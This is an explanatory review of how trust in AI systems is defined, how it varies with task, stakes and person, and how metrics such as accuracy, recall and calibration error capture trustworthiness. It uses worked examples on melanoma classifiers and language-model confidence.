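# Trust and trustworthiness in AI systems: how they are measured, how they depend on context, and whether the measurements match the trust people hold

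## What trust and trustworthiness mean when the trusted thing is an AI system

Trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is, roughly, people's willingness to depend on AI systems when they have something to lose and cannot be sure of the outcome. Psychologists, philosophers, computer scientists and regulators all study trust, but they mean rather different things by it. Engineers mostly work on trustworthiness, the quality in a system that would justify trust. They measure how often a system is right, how it handles unusual inputs and whether it treats groups of people alike, and they offer the results as reasons to trust it. The people who use these systems or are affected by their decisions rarely see the measurements and form their opinions from other information. How closely the measurements match people's trust is partly an empirical question, but it also depends on what "trust" means.

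*Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of programs that sort photographs of skin lesions into likely cancers and likely harmless ones. In testing, these programs match doctors and often outperform them, but some do markedly worse on dark skin, and nobody can readily reconstruct how a given photograph led to a given verdict. A family doctor who says she trusts such a program could mean any of four things, which *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of research in psychology and neighbouring fields, distinguishes. She may mean that the program is usually right. She may mean that she would be willing to let it decide about a doubtful mole when she is unsure herself. She may mean only that she habitually uses it and does what it suggests. Or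 she may mean something closer to what she would mean if she said she trusted a colleague, that it is honest and on the patient's side.

### Two definitions

Most psychologists start from a definition that comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which had employees and their managers in mind, defines trust as the willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party" because the trustor (the one who trusts) expects that party to do a particular thing that matters to the trustor. The definition applies whether or not the trustor can check on the other party or control what they do. This definition separates trust from predictability, cooperation and risk-taking in general. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but that doesn't make employees more willing to bring it to him.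 An employee can cooperate with a colleague he distrusts if a powerful manager would punish foul play. A farmer who plants a crop gambles on rain without trusting the weather, because there is no other party for the farmer to be vulnerable to.

In this model, a person's trust is based on their estimate of the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability means skill in a specific domain. Benevolence means wanting to do the trustor good, apart from any profit motive. Integrity means keeping to principles that the trustor finds acceptable, so consistently pursuing profit at all costs does not by itself give a firm integrity. Mayer and colleagues add the trustor's propensity to trust, a general disposition that matters most before the trustor has information about the particular party.

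*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) adapts the earlier model of trust between people to machines. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help a person reach their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". It replaces the older model's ability, integrity and benevolence with performance, process and purpose. Lee and See were responding to cases such as the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In other cases, paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

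| Mayer and colleagues, on people | Lee and See, on automation | A doctor's question about the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance: what the system does, and how reliably | How often is it right about lesions like this one? |
| Integrity | Process: how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation | Does it go by the lesion, or by something irrelevant in the photograph? |
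| Benevolence | Purpose: why its designers built it, and whether people are using it for that | Did its makers intend it for screening patients like mine? |

The translation is weakest in the bottom row. Lee and See accept that automation has no intentions of its own, but answer that it embodies those of its designers. Yet "its makers intended it for this job" is a much weaker claim than "it wishes me well". Everett and colleagues notice this gap in a questionnaire built on the same scheme, where the items about purpose are about whether the machine has a specific task. A system can have a specific task and do it well even if the task is a bad one.

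Trust in machines can also develop in a different order from trust between people, which often begins with observed reliability and later develops into faith. Lee and See describe an experiment in which operators read a description of what an automated system was for and had faith in it before they had seen much of its performance.

### From a system's quality to a person's behaviour

Much confusion in this field comes from using one word for several connected concepts. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues separated these concepts in their 2025 paper *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* Actual trustworthiness is how well the system meets a given trustor's standards for a given task, whether or not the trustor knows how well it does. Perceived trustworthiness is the trustor's estimate of this, based on the available cues. Trust is the willingness to depend on the system. Reliance is behaviour,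 such as following the system's output or giving it the task.

Each of these can be present while the next is missing. The classifier might be better than the doctor at spotting melanoma, but she thinks poorly of it because she watched it miss an obvious one in its first week. It has actual trustworthiness, but she does not perceive it. Her partner in the practice accepts that the program is accurate and that its makers meant well, but still does not want to depend on software where cancer is concerned. His low propensity to trust keeps his good opinion from turning into willingness. A third doctor is willing to depend on it, but examines a lesion on a patient's eyelid herself because a mistake there would do too much harm. According to Mayer and colleagues, people weigh their trust against the risk they see in the situation, and act on it only where the trust is greater. Lee and See also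 mention operators who trust an automatic system and mean to use it, but do not have time to switch it on.

People can also perceive trustworthiness that is absent, and they can rely on a system without trusting it. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, a survey of the philosophical literature, recall Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients very likely thought she was trustworthy when she was not. Schlicker and colleagues note that time pressure or social conformity can make people follow a system they do not particularly trust. Everett and colleagues cite a cross-cultural study in which people reported trusting AI moral advisers less than human ones, but revised their judgements about as much on the advice of either. So nobody can tell from a hospital's usage log whether its doctors trust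 the classifier.

The phrase "I trust it" also leaves out what the thing is trusted to do. Durán and Pozzi describe trust as a relation with three parts, in which x trusts y to do z. People trust a physician to prescribe medicine but not to repair their car, and nobody thinks this inconsistent. The phrase "trustworthy AI" names only y, leaving out who trusts the system and what they trust it to do. That omission does little harm when we talk about people, who tend to be as honest in one task as in the next. But if a classifier does well on pale skin and badly on dark skin, how far it can be trusted depends on the patient.

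Lee and See use three terms to describe how well a person's trust follows such differences. Calibration is the match between trust and what the system can do; too much trust leads to misuse and too little to disuse. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the machine as a whole. A doctor whose trust is well calibrated on average over a year of patients could still trust the system too much or too little for a particular patient.

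### Can anyone trust a machine?

Many philosophers would say that these doctors are misusing the word, because trust is more than reliance. To rely on something is to act on the supposition that it will do what you need, as people do with seat belts and central heating. Trusting someone adds an assumption about why they will do it. For Annette Baier, who wrote an influential essay on trust in 1986, the reason is good will; for Katherine Hawley, it is commitment. Durán and Pozzi explain the difference through the feelings that are appropriate after a failure. It makes sense to feel betrayed by a friend who gives away a secret, and to expect an apology, but not to feel that way about a car that won't start.

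The objection to trustworthy AI follows in three steps, which Zanotti and colleagues set out:

1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or good will, or keeps to moral obligations, towards the trustor.
2. AI systems have no motives, good will or moral obligations.
3. So AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

On this view, AI systems are neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, because the terms don't apply to them. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the expert group behind the European Commission's 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense". Mark Ryan, writing in 2020, wanted to speak of "reliable AI" instead. He considered a purely rational account, in which trusting someone means betting on how they will behave. A machine could be trusted in that sense, but according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary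 of his paper, he doubted that this is what people usually mean by trust. There is also a practical worry that if people accept that a machine can betray their trust, the company that built it can blame the machine.

A few philosophers dispute the second step, defining intention loosely enough that software can have one. Most dispute the first. One group, whose position Zanotti and colleagues describe, defines trust in a medical AI system as reliance without monitoring. A doctor begins by checking the classifier's results and adjusting her opinion of it, and she trusts it once she relies on it without checking. This describes something that does happen, and the crew of the Royal Majesty would fit it exactly. But people do not monitor their seat belts either, so it is hard to see what the definition adds to reliance apart from inattention. Others place the trust elsewhere. On one account in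 Durán and Pozzi's survey, users trust the designers and developers and never the system. This keeps the responsibility where the critics want it, though it fits awkwardly with a user who could not name any of those people.

Zanotti and colleagues prefer to start from the purpose of the notion of trustworthiness. The Commission's guidelines list seven requirements, and accuracy falls under just one of them, technical robustness. The others include privacy, human oversight, fairness and accountability. Regulators wanted one word that covered all of these, and "reliable" is too narrow. Zanotti and colleagues therefore propose two notions of trust, one for people and one for AI systems. In both, the trustor is vulnerable and uncertain, needs the other to be reliable, and needs a kind of guarantee beyond reliability. When someone climbs a rickety ladder while a colleague holds it, that guarantee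 is the colleague's moral obligation not to let go on purpose. With an AI system, it is the fairness and transparency of the system's design and the presence of human oversight.

One could object that a fair and transparent machine is merely reliable in more respects, and that a guarantee is only as trustworthy as the people behind it. I doubt the two sides can settle this by comparing definitions, and Zanotti and colleagues more or less concede this about the older accounts. *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (Viehoff, 2023) explicitly treats the question as conceptual engineering, which means deciding what a concept should be used for before deciding what it should cover.

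Everett and colleagues argue that even if the philosophers are right about what trust is, people still treat AI systems as things they can trust. People apply social rules to computers and see personalities in them. In virtual reality, they shift their moral judgements to agree with a group of AI avatars, as they do with a group of humans. In a 2026 study by Landes, Claessens and Everett, participants thought the sentence "I trust the AI" sounded natural, but not the same sentence about the moon or the number five.

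None of this refutes the objection, and a critic who thinks that talk of trustworthy machines breeds confusion could cite it as evidence. But it does bear on the psychology of trust. Mayer and colleagues limited their definition to a party whom the trustor *perceives* as acting with volition, so whether a party qualifies depends on what the trustor believes. The weather a farmer relies on does not qualify, but a chatbot may for many of its users.

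### Performance trust and moral trust

If people trust machines somewhat as they trust one another, evidence that a system is accurate will resolve only some of their doubts. Everett and colleagues therefore separate performance trust, which concerns whether a system is capable and reliable, from moral trust, which concerns whether it is ethical and sincere. Moral trust requires only that people judge the system as though it were a moral agent, whether or not it is one.

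People can trust a system's performance without trusting its morality. Autonomous weapons with better sensors might be more efficient than soldiers, but people strongly distrust them, largely because they see them as less moral. Sincerity was rarely an issue with early automation, since an autopilot makes no assertions, but it matters now that chatbots have a reputation for "lying". In a study of 20 AI systems, Claessens and Everett found that judgements of both performance and morality were associated with overall trust, but that performance was the stronger indicator for systems such as Google Maps and morality for systems such as autonomous killer drones. Many questionnaires do not clearly separate the two. One widely used scale combines "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity" into a single score.

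The review's larger argument is that nobody can build trust into a machine. Engineers can make a system safe and accurate, but trust is something people infer, often automatically and from limited information. Their inferences vary with the system and with their own dispositions and cultures. People's interests also affect their trust, and Everett and colleagues think researchers have neglected this. People are less likely to see an AI system as unjust when its unfair decision benefits them, and in a die-rolling task they cheated more when they could hand the decision to an opaque algorithm. In such cases, willingness to depend on a system may have little to do with how good people think it is.

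The paper therefore rejects the assumption that more trust is better, and argues that developers should aim for systems that deserve trust, whether or not people trust them. It also cautions that the evidence may become outdated. Much of it comes from studies that looked at people at a single point in time, and the older studies used systems, such as the automation of 2004 or the forecasting algorithms of the following decade, that are very unlike the chatbots people now use every day.

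## How the task, the stakes and the person change what counts as trustworthy

Actual trustworthiness is relative to a person's standards, so two people could know everything about the same program and still disagree about whether it is trustworthy, without either being wrong. Schlicker and colleagues' Trustworthiness Assessment Model (TrAM) describes how a person judges trustworthiness and how those judgements pass from one person to another.

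### From the facts to a judgement

In the TrAM, system characteristics are the facts about a system, which are the same whoever uses it. They include its accuracy on a given set of test cases, its training data, its interface and the company that made it. Nobody knows all of a system's characteristics.

A person's standards are their answer to the question "What makes a system trustworthy for me?" Schlicker and colleagues compare these standards to a list of requirements, which depends on the person's goals, their culture, the laws they work under and how well they could do the job without the system. Actual trustworthiness is how someone who knew all the facts would mark the system against each requirement on that list.

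People can need different levels of accuracy from the same program. Suppose two doctors both want a program that gives better results than they would get alone. One that is right 85% of the time may be good enough for a novice, but an expert may already do better than that and would need 95%. A program's accuracy can also differ between people who have the same standard. Suppose two patients both want a melanoma classifier to be right at least 90% of the time. If it is 95% accurate on light skin and 80% accurate on dark skin, it meets the standard only for the patient with light skin, and its average accuracy over all patients would not show this.

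A system's actual trustworthiness can also change while its software stays the same. A program that identifies viruses becomes less accurate as the viruses mutate. A doctor may expect more from the program as her own diagnoses improve, which makes it less trustworthy for her. The definition also implies, oddly, that the program becomes more trustworthy for her if she lowers her standards.

People may also not know their own standards well. In one of the paper's examples, Alice and Bob agree that a system should be fair. Alice means that it should treat everyone equally, whatever their attributes. Bob assumes that people who contribute more should receive more, though he has never spelled this out. They could go for some time without noticing the difference, until they disagree about a particular decision.

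### How the judgement goes wrong

In practice, people fill in the list themselves without knowing all the facts, and leave some boxes blank because they are unsure. They rely on cues such as a few outputs, an accuracy figure in the manual, the program's response time or a company's logo. Schlicker and colleagues took this idea from psychological research on how people judge one another. Someone who meets a talkative person in colourful clothes may conclude that the person is an extravert, though nobody can observe extraversion directly. According to the psychologist David Funder, such a judgement is accurate only if it meets four conditions, which the TrAM also applies to judgements of machines.

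The first is relevance, which means the cue must have something to do with how well the system meets the person's standards. Test results on patients like the doctor's own are highly relevant, and the brand's popularity is much less so. A humanlike voice may be irrelevant, since a manufacturer can give one to any system, good or bad, but people often trust a system more for having one. The second is availability. The quality of the photographs used in training would be relevant to the doctor, but the manufacturer may not release information about it.

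The other two conditions depend on the person. The doctor has to detect the cue, and she may miss it if she is in a hurry or if the information is behind a faint link at the bottom of the screen. She also has to use it properly, by interpreting it correctly and giving it the right weight. People often fail to do this. They give more weight to errors they see early than to later ones, and laypeople seem to rely more on a handful of their own experiences with a system than on the results of large-scale testing.

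A judgement needs all four conditions, so improving only one may help little. A company that publishes more test results makes more cues available, but this doesn't help a doctor who never sees them or who misreads them. People's standards also affect which cues they look for. For example, someone who cares about privacy might read the terms and conditions that another user accepts without reading.

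The TrAM is a conceptual model. Schlicker and colleagues drew on earlier experiments for parts of it but did not test it as a whole. Testing it would be difficult because a researcher would need to know a person's standards to find out whether that person had judged a system accurately, and people often don't state their standards.

### What an error costs

People can differ over which errors matter as well as how many are acceptable. Suppose two models, X and Y, each examine 1,000 photographs of skin lesions and get 100 wrong, so both are 90% accurate. X raises 80 false alarms, mistaking harmless spots for cancer, and misses 20 cancers. Y raises 20 false alarms and misses 80 cancers. A doctor who thinks a missed cancer is ten times as bad as a needless biopsy can give each miss a weight of 10 and each false alarm a weight of 1. The weighted total is then 80 × 1 + 20 × 10 = 280 for X and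 20 × 1 + 80 × 10 = 820 for Y.

Suppose two email filters make the same numbers of errors. A false alarm sends a genuine message to the junk folder, and a miss lets an advertisement through. For someone who would rather delete ten advertisements than lose one genuine message, a false alarm is worse than a miss, so the ranking reverses.

| Model | False alarms | Misses | Total cost if a miss costs 10 and a false alarm 1 | Total cost if a miss costs 1 and a false alarm 10 |
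|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 20 | 280 | 820 |
| Y | 20 | 80 | 820 | 280 |

More generally, if a false alarm does harm *f* and a miss does harm *m*, X's errors do 80*f* + 20*m* of harm and Y's do 20*f* + 80*m*. Y's errors therefore do 60(*m* − *f*) more harm than X's, so X is the better choice for anyone who thinks a miss is even slightly worse than a false alarm.

How much worse a miss is than a false alarm also affects whether the doctor should use a model at all. Suppose that on the same 1,000 photographs she would raise 60 false alarms and miss 25 cancers without any help. She is more accurate than X, with 85 errors to its 100. But if she counts a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm, her errors have a weighted total of 60 + 250 = 310, and X's have a total of only 280. If her standard is that a program should do better than she would, X meets it despite being less accurate. A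 colleague with the same error rates who thinks a miss is only three times as bad would do slightly better without X, with a total of 135 compared with 140. The break-even point is where a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm.

Doctors disagree about how good a tool has to be. *Trust criteria for artificial intelligence in health* (Kostick-Quenet, Lang and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with physicians, nurse coordinators and patients about a planned program for predicting how long people with advanced heart failure would survive after receiving an implanted heart pump. Some physicians wanted about 70% accuracy, and others wanted 90% or more. Some demanded more accuracy for the decision whether to implant the pump, which could be a matter of life or death, than for predicting complications afterwards. Interviewees also meant different things by accuracy. One physician wanted predictive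 values, the shares of a tool's positive and negative predictions that turn out to be right, because the question was "how much of it can you believe?" Patients mostly spoke of an algorithm being right or wrong.

### Tasks that seem to suit a machine

People also have opinions about which tasks suit a machine. In *Let the Machine Decide*, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) summarise six experiments with more than 56,000 participants. In one, they advertised financial advice and dating advice, from either a human or an algorithm, and counted how often people clicked. The type of adviser made little difference for financial advice, where 1.8% clicked on the advertisement for a human and 1.6% on the one for an algorithm, but for dating advice the figures were 2.1% and 0.5%.

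Castelo and colleagues attribute this to how objective a task seems. People think that machines are good at logic but lack emotion and intuition, so they trust them more with tasks that seem to be about measurable facts than with tasks that seem to be matters of opinion or feeling. But how objective a task seems is easy to change. The researchers gave people an algorithm's forecast of a stock index, and told some of them that stock prices depend on numerical indicators and others that feelings and intuition drive prices. Reliance on the algorithm was 0.41 with the first description and 0.22 with the second. Among participants who had also read that algorithms can create art and music and understand emotions, reliance was nearly the same with both descriptions, at 0.40 and 0.36. According to Boston University's summary of the research, *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, people were also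 more likely to click on a Facebook advertisement for algorithmic dating advice if it claimed that quantifiable data are the best way to choose a partner.

These changes in wording did not affect how well the algorithms performed. But when a task seemed subjective, people were sometimes less persuaded by the researchers' evidence that an algorithm was better than a human. In TrAM terms, a relevant cue was available and people probably detected it, but they gave it little weight.

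The experiments date from 2019, and the explanation relies on what people believed about machines then. Castelo and colleagues already thought the belief that machines lack soft skills was becoming inaccurate. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) had participants evaluate answers to objective and subjective economic questions, and varied the information they received about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers. This suggests that people who avoid algorithms for subjective tasks may not think less of what the algorithms produce. It is compatible with the earlier result, because rating an answer after reading it is different from choosing an adviser before seeing any advice.

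People's preferences in a comparison may also differ from what they do. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) point out that millions of Americans use dating websites, which find potential partners with algorithms. The clicks on the advertisements show that people prefer a human matchmaker, but not that they would refuse an algorithm if offered one.

Trust may depend on whether the machine's abilities seem to fit the job. Everett and colleagues cite a survey of 10,000 people in 20 countries, who feared AI more in an occupation the less they thought its abilities matched those the occupation requires. They also report a meta-analysis in which a system's performance predicted trust in all five categories of AI, but predicted it better for general algorithms and automated vehicles than for social robots and chatbots. How much performance mattered also varied in Claessens and Everett's comparison of 20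 systems. A system's manner may have to fit as well. Dolan reported in *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (2026) that people's trust in AI systems that gave moral recommendations depended on how well the systems' communication style matched the severity of the situation.

### Whether higher stakes mean less trust

The physicians with the heart pump patients said they demanded more of a system when more depended on it, and Castelo and colleagues found people less willing to rely on algorithms when the consequences were serious. In *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making*, Marmolejo-Ramos, Marrone and colleagues (2025) examined the effect of stakes in 20 countries. Their 1,921 participants read 12 short scenarios. Six described low-stakes systems, such as an app that recommends restaurants or music, and six described high-stakes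 systems, such as software that selects job candidates, supports court decisions or controls a car's brakes. After each scenario, participants rated from 0 to 5 how likely they were to trust the system regularly and to recommend it to others.

They trusted the low-stakes systems more, but how much more depended on their statistical literacy, which the researchers measured with 14 test questions. People who did better on the test trusted algorithms more when the stakes were low and less when they were high. In the researchers' statistical model, someone who got every question wrong would rate low-stakes systems only about a quarter of a point above high-stakes ones. For someone who got every question right, the gap would be about one and a half points. (These figures are for scenarios that included a sentence about the algorithm's method; without it, the second gap is somewhat smaller.)

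Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues think people who understand statistics know that a model with high average accuracy can still fail badly in individual cases. This is plausible, but they did not test it. People who understand statistics could have higher standards for important decisions, or they could have the same standards as everyone else and interpret the cues differently, and the ratings would look the same either way.

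It's also not certain that the stakes caused the difference. Nearly all the low-stakes systems recommended or sorted things for the user, while most of the high-stakes ones made decisions about other people, such as defendants and job applicants. Participants may have objected to a machine judging people, whatever the stakes. The researchers acknowledge that they did not check whether participants shared their view of the stakes, and that choosing a restaurant may matter more in some cultures than in others. They recruited through social media, and participants' average age was 26.

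*The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Angrisani, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,491 people in the United States read news about advances either in AI or in other areas of science. They trusted the AI advances less, but the difference was smallest in medicine, where the stakes are high, and largest in personal relationships. This conflicts with the idea that higher stakes mean less trust. Castelo and colleagues' distinction between objective and subjective tasks would predict the result better. But the experiment compared AI with other science, so people could still demand a great deal of medical AI if they demand nearly as much of any medical advance.

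Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) compared two settings in which people depend on an expert whose work they can't check. They showed 166 participants a video of a technician scanning a leg for a blood clot and asked them to imagine being the patient. The technician either consulted a reference book, asked an AI system to check the scan, or worked while an AI system monitored the scan automatically. In half the conditions the technician made two errors and corrected them, but the scan always succeeded and the AI was never wrong. The researchers combined the results with those of an earlier study of academic advising, which had a similar design and 157 participants.

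When the expert made errors, participants gave lower ratings on all eight measures of the expert, in both settings. Kim and colleagues found no sign that the penalty was larger in medicine, but most of the groups had fewer than 30 people, so the study could have missed a modest difference. The use of AI affected the expert's reputation differently in the two settings. In medicine, participants rated the technician's expertise at 5.71 out of 7 when the AI monitored the scan automatically, 4.99 when the technician asked it for help, and 4.61 when there was no AI. In advising, all three ratings were between 5.67 and 5.87.

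Kim and colleagues rightly decline to attribute this to the higher stakes in medicine. The advising study used an interactive interface instead of a video, and the two professions differ in many other ways. The technician without AI was also rated much lower than the adviser without AI, which left more room for improvement. Participants who commented on the study sometimes saw a request for help as a sign of inexperience and automatic monitoring as a safeguard, though others thought asking for help was conscientious. If that explains the ratings, participants drew different conclusions from the same AI system giving the same correct advice, depending on who had switched it on.

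### Differences between people

In the 20-country study by Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues, trust ratings differed more between people than between scenarios, which ranged from music to court decisions. After adjusting for stakes, literacy, age, gender, country and familiarity with AI, differences between individuals accounted for about 16% of the variation and differences between scenarios for about 2%. Each additional point of self-rated familiarity, on a scale from 0 to 5, was associated with about half a point more trust. Propensity to trust correlated so strongly with the ratings (*r* = 0.69) that the researchers left it out of the model. So a large part of what looks like a judgement about a particular hiring program may be an attitude the person already had.

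This general attitude is partly specific to machines. Everett and colleagues found that people in England who were more inclined to trust other people were also more inclined to trust automation, but the correlation was only moderate (about 0.45). Gender differences depend on the system. Women trusted an autonomous "robo-cop" more than men did, while among older adults, men trusted social robots more than women did. People also trust self-driving cars more for others than for themselves.

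Two groups can trust algorithms to a similar degree for different reasons. In one experiment that Everett and colleagues describe, participants in the United States and India trusted algorithms about equally. Americans who worried that an algorithm would overlook what was unique about them trusted algorithms less, whereas familiarity with the algorithm mattered more for Indians. A developer who looked only at the average ratings might conclude that the same improvements would increase trust in both groups.

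*Warmth, Competence, and the Determinants of Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 2,187 people in China (2024), compared 19 factors and found that those related to the AI affected trust more than those related to the person or the context. The AI's warmth and competence mattered most. But the survey measured these qualities as people perceived them, and a test of the system might not find them.

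### Whether a general standard is possible

Even if trustworthiness depends on each person's standards, a general standard is possible and a certificate for trustworthy AI can be meaningful, partly because people's standards overlap in practice. Schlicker and colleagues argue that these standards are not arbitrary, because public debate, law and a common understanding of the word "trustworthy" shape them. In the interviews about the heart pump, physicians and patients used different vocabulary and physicians disagreed about the numbers, but both groups wanted accurate predictions, a test on new patients, and training data from relevant cases. The evidence is limited to 38 interviews about a single tool, but the people interviewed had very different expertise and very different things to lose.

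People with different standards can also agree on a choice. A doctor who thinks a missed cancer is twice as bad as a false alarm and one who thinks it is fifty times as bad will both choose model X over model Y. If a third model made fewer errors of both kinds than X, everybody would prefer it, however they weighed the two errors. A regulator could therefore set some minimum requirements without settling how bad each error is.

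Where people disagree, an institution can choose a standard for them. Schlicker and colleagues expect that authorities will approve AI systems for high-risk uses only if the systems meet requirements agreed within a particular community. The same system might then count as trustworthy in the United States but not in the European Union. Such a standard applies to everyone in one place who uses a system for the same purpose, but it is not universal.

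The objection does show how such a standard can go wrong. A committee could agree that systems must be fair without specifying whether it means Alice's fairness or Bob's. Or it could require melanoma classifiers to be 90% accurate on average. If nine in ten of the test photographs showed light skin, the classifier that is 95% accurate on light skin and 80% on dark skin would score 93.5% and be certified, even though it falls short of 90% for patients with dark skin. Requiring 90% for each group separately would fix this, and it would still be a general standard.

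A harder problem is that the TrAM takes people's standards as they are. Schlicker and colleagues accept that lowering one's standards makes a system more trustworthy, and think this can be useful when people unrealistically expect near perfection. But an employer might want a hiring program that quietly rejects older applicants. A program that did so reliably would meet his standards, so by this definition it would be trustworthy for him. The applicants, who never chose the program, would not find it trustworthy by their own standards. The TrAM can explain why he and the applicants disagree, but not whose standards should count, which is a question for ethics and law.

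## What machine-learning metrics of trustworthiness compute

A technical metric is a number that summarises a system's outputs on a set of test cases, such as the share of skin lesions that a classifier labels correctly. Computer scientists usually divide trustworthiness into several properties and measure each one separately. *Rethinking Trust in Responsible AI* (Tropmann-Frick, Gille and colleagues, 2025) points out that they concentrate on properties with established formulas, such as fairness, robustness and privacy. Other properties, such as whether a system leaves people in meaningful control, are only partly measurable. Even the established formulas depend on choices about which test cases to use, which answers count as correct and how to average the results, and the final figure does not show these choices.

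### Accuracy, precision and recall

Accuracy is the share of a program's answers that match the labels, which are the correct answers for a set of test cases. Models X and Y from the earlier example were both 90% accurate on 1,000 photographs. Suppose 100 of those photographs show cancer. A third program, Z, which calls every lesion harmless without examining the photograph, would also be 90% accurate.

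Precision is the share of a program's alarms that are right. Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of cancers that the program catches.

| Program | Cancers caught | Cancers missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 20 | 80 | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| Y | 20 | 80 | 20 | 90% | 50% | 20% |
| Z | 0 | 100 | 0 | 90% | no alarms | 0% |

X and Y have the same accuracy and precision, and only recall shows that Y misses four cancers in five. Recall alone would be just as misleading, because a program that called every lesion cancerous would score 100%.

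Accuracy is a good summary only if both kinds of case are about equally common and every case matters equally, as Campagner, Angius and Cabitza explain in *A Question of Trust* (2023). They recommend less familiar measures, such as Youden's J, which adds recall to specificity (the share of harmless lesions that the program does not flag) and subtracts 1. A perfect program scores 1. Z scores 0, X scores 0.80 + 0.91 − 1 = 0.71, and Y scores 0.20 + 0.98 − 1 = 0.18.

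But J also gives the two kinds of error different weights. With 100 cancers and 900 harmless lesions, one missed cancer lowers J by 1/100 and one false alarm lowers it by 1/900, so a miss counts nine times as much. That ratio comes from the number of photographs of each kind, not from anyone's judgement of the harm, though some doctors might agree with it.

Precision also depends on the mix of cancers and harmless lesions, so a figure from one test applies only to patients like those in that test. X raises false alarms on about 9% of harmless lesions. If a family practice used X on 1,000 lesions of which only 10 were cancers, X would catch 8 of the cancers and raise 88 false alarms. Its precision would fall from 50% to about 8%, although its recall would not change.

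The labels may also be wrong. Suppose doctors supplied them and mislabelled 5% of the photographs. A program that agrees with 90% of the labels could then be right about 85% to 95% of the lesions. It would be right about only 85% if it repeated all the doctors' mistakes, which is a real risk when it was trained on the same doctors' labels. Campagner and colleagues therefore want developers to report how much the labellers agreed with one another.

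With language models, testers also have to decide what counts as the model's answer. They can grade a reply the model writes, or compare the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. According to *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026), the same model can score differently under the two methods.

These figures don't measure what happens when a doctor uses the program. To measure this, Campagner and colleagues propose comparing doctors who use it with similar doctors who don't. If errors fell from 10% to 8% of decisions, the program would prevent one mistake in every 50 decisions. A program with excellent recall could still prevent no mistakes if it caught only the cancers the doctors would have found anyway.

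### Calibration error

Many systems state how confident they are in their answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) explains that if two models are each right 90% of the time, the one whose confidence drops when it is wrong is more useful. A model is perfectly calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other confidence level.

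The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence and finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 80 right, then gives another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10 in the first bin and zero in the second. Each bin holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

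A lower ECE is better, but a model can have a perfect ECE even if its confidence doesn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. The model got 140 of its 200 answers right, so if it had stated 70% confidence every time, its ECE would have been zero. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) warns about this case. The Brier score and AUROC both reveal the problem. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 means the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

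| Measure | Model says 90% or 60% | Model always says 70% |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.205 | 0.210 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.50 |

AUROC has the opposite weakness. It would stay the same if a model added ten points to every confidence figure, because the order of the answers would not change. *CALIBER* (2026) therefore reports all three measures together.

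ECE also depends on how the answers are grouped into bins. Suppose that 70 of the answers with 60% confidence had been right instead of 60. The model would be ten points underconfident in that bin and ten points overconfident in the other, with an ECE of 0.10. A tester who put all 200 answers into a single bin would report an ECE of zero, because average confidence and accuracy would both be 75%. Overconfidence on some kinds of question can also cancel out underconfidence on others. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that language models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest.

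Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish three things that "confidence" can mean for a language model: the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer, the figure it states when asked how confident it is, and the hedging in its prose. A model can be well calibrated in one of these and badly in another. Most users see only the text, so a good score based on internal probabilities may have little to do with the cues they have. Calibration is harder to measure for long free-form answers, because they can be partly right and researchers haven't agreed on how to define confidence or correctness for them.

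*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 language models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each, and had them state a probability with every answer. Someone who guessed among the four options and always said 25% would get an average Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the models scored higher, which is worse. The researchers conclude that accuracy and calibration are different qualities, partly because the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. This is weak evidence, because Gemini and the model they call best calibrated, Claude Opus 4.6, both scored 0.103. Stronger evidence comes from a human volunteer who got only 70.5% of the questions right, compared with Gemini's 82.7%, but had a Brier score of 0.105, and so must have been better at recognising which answers were doubtful.

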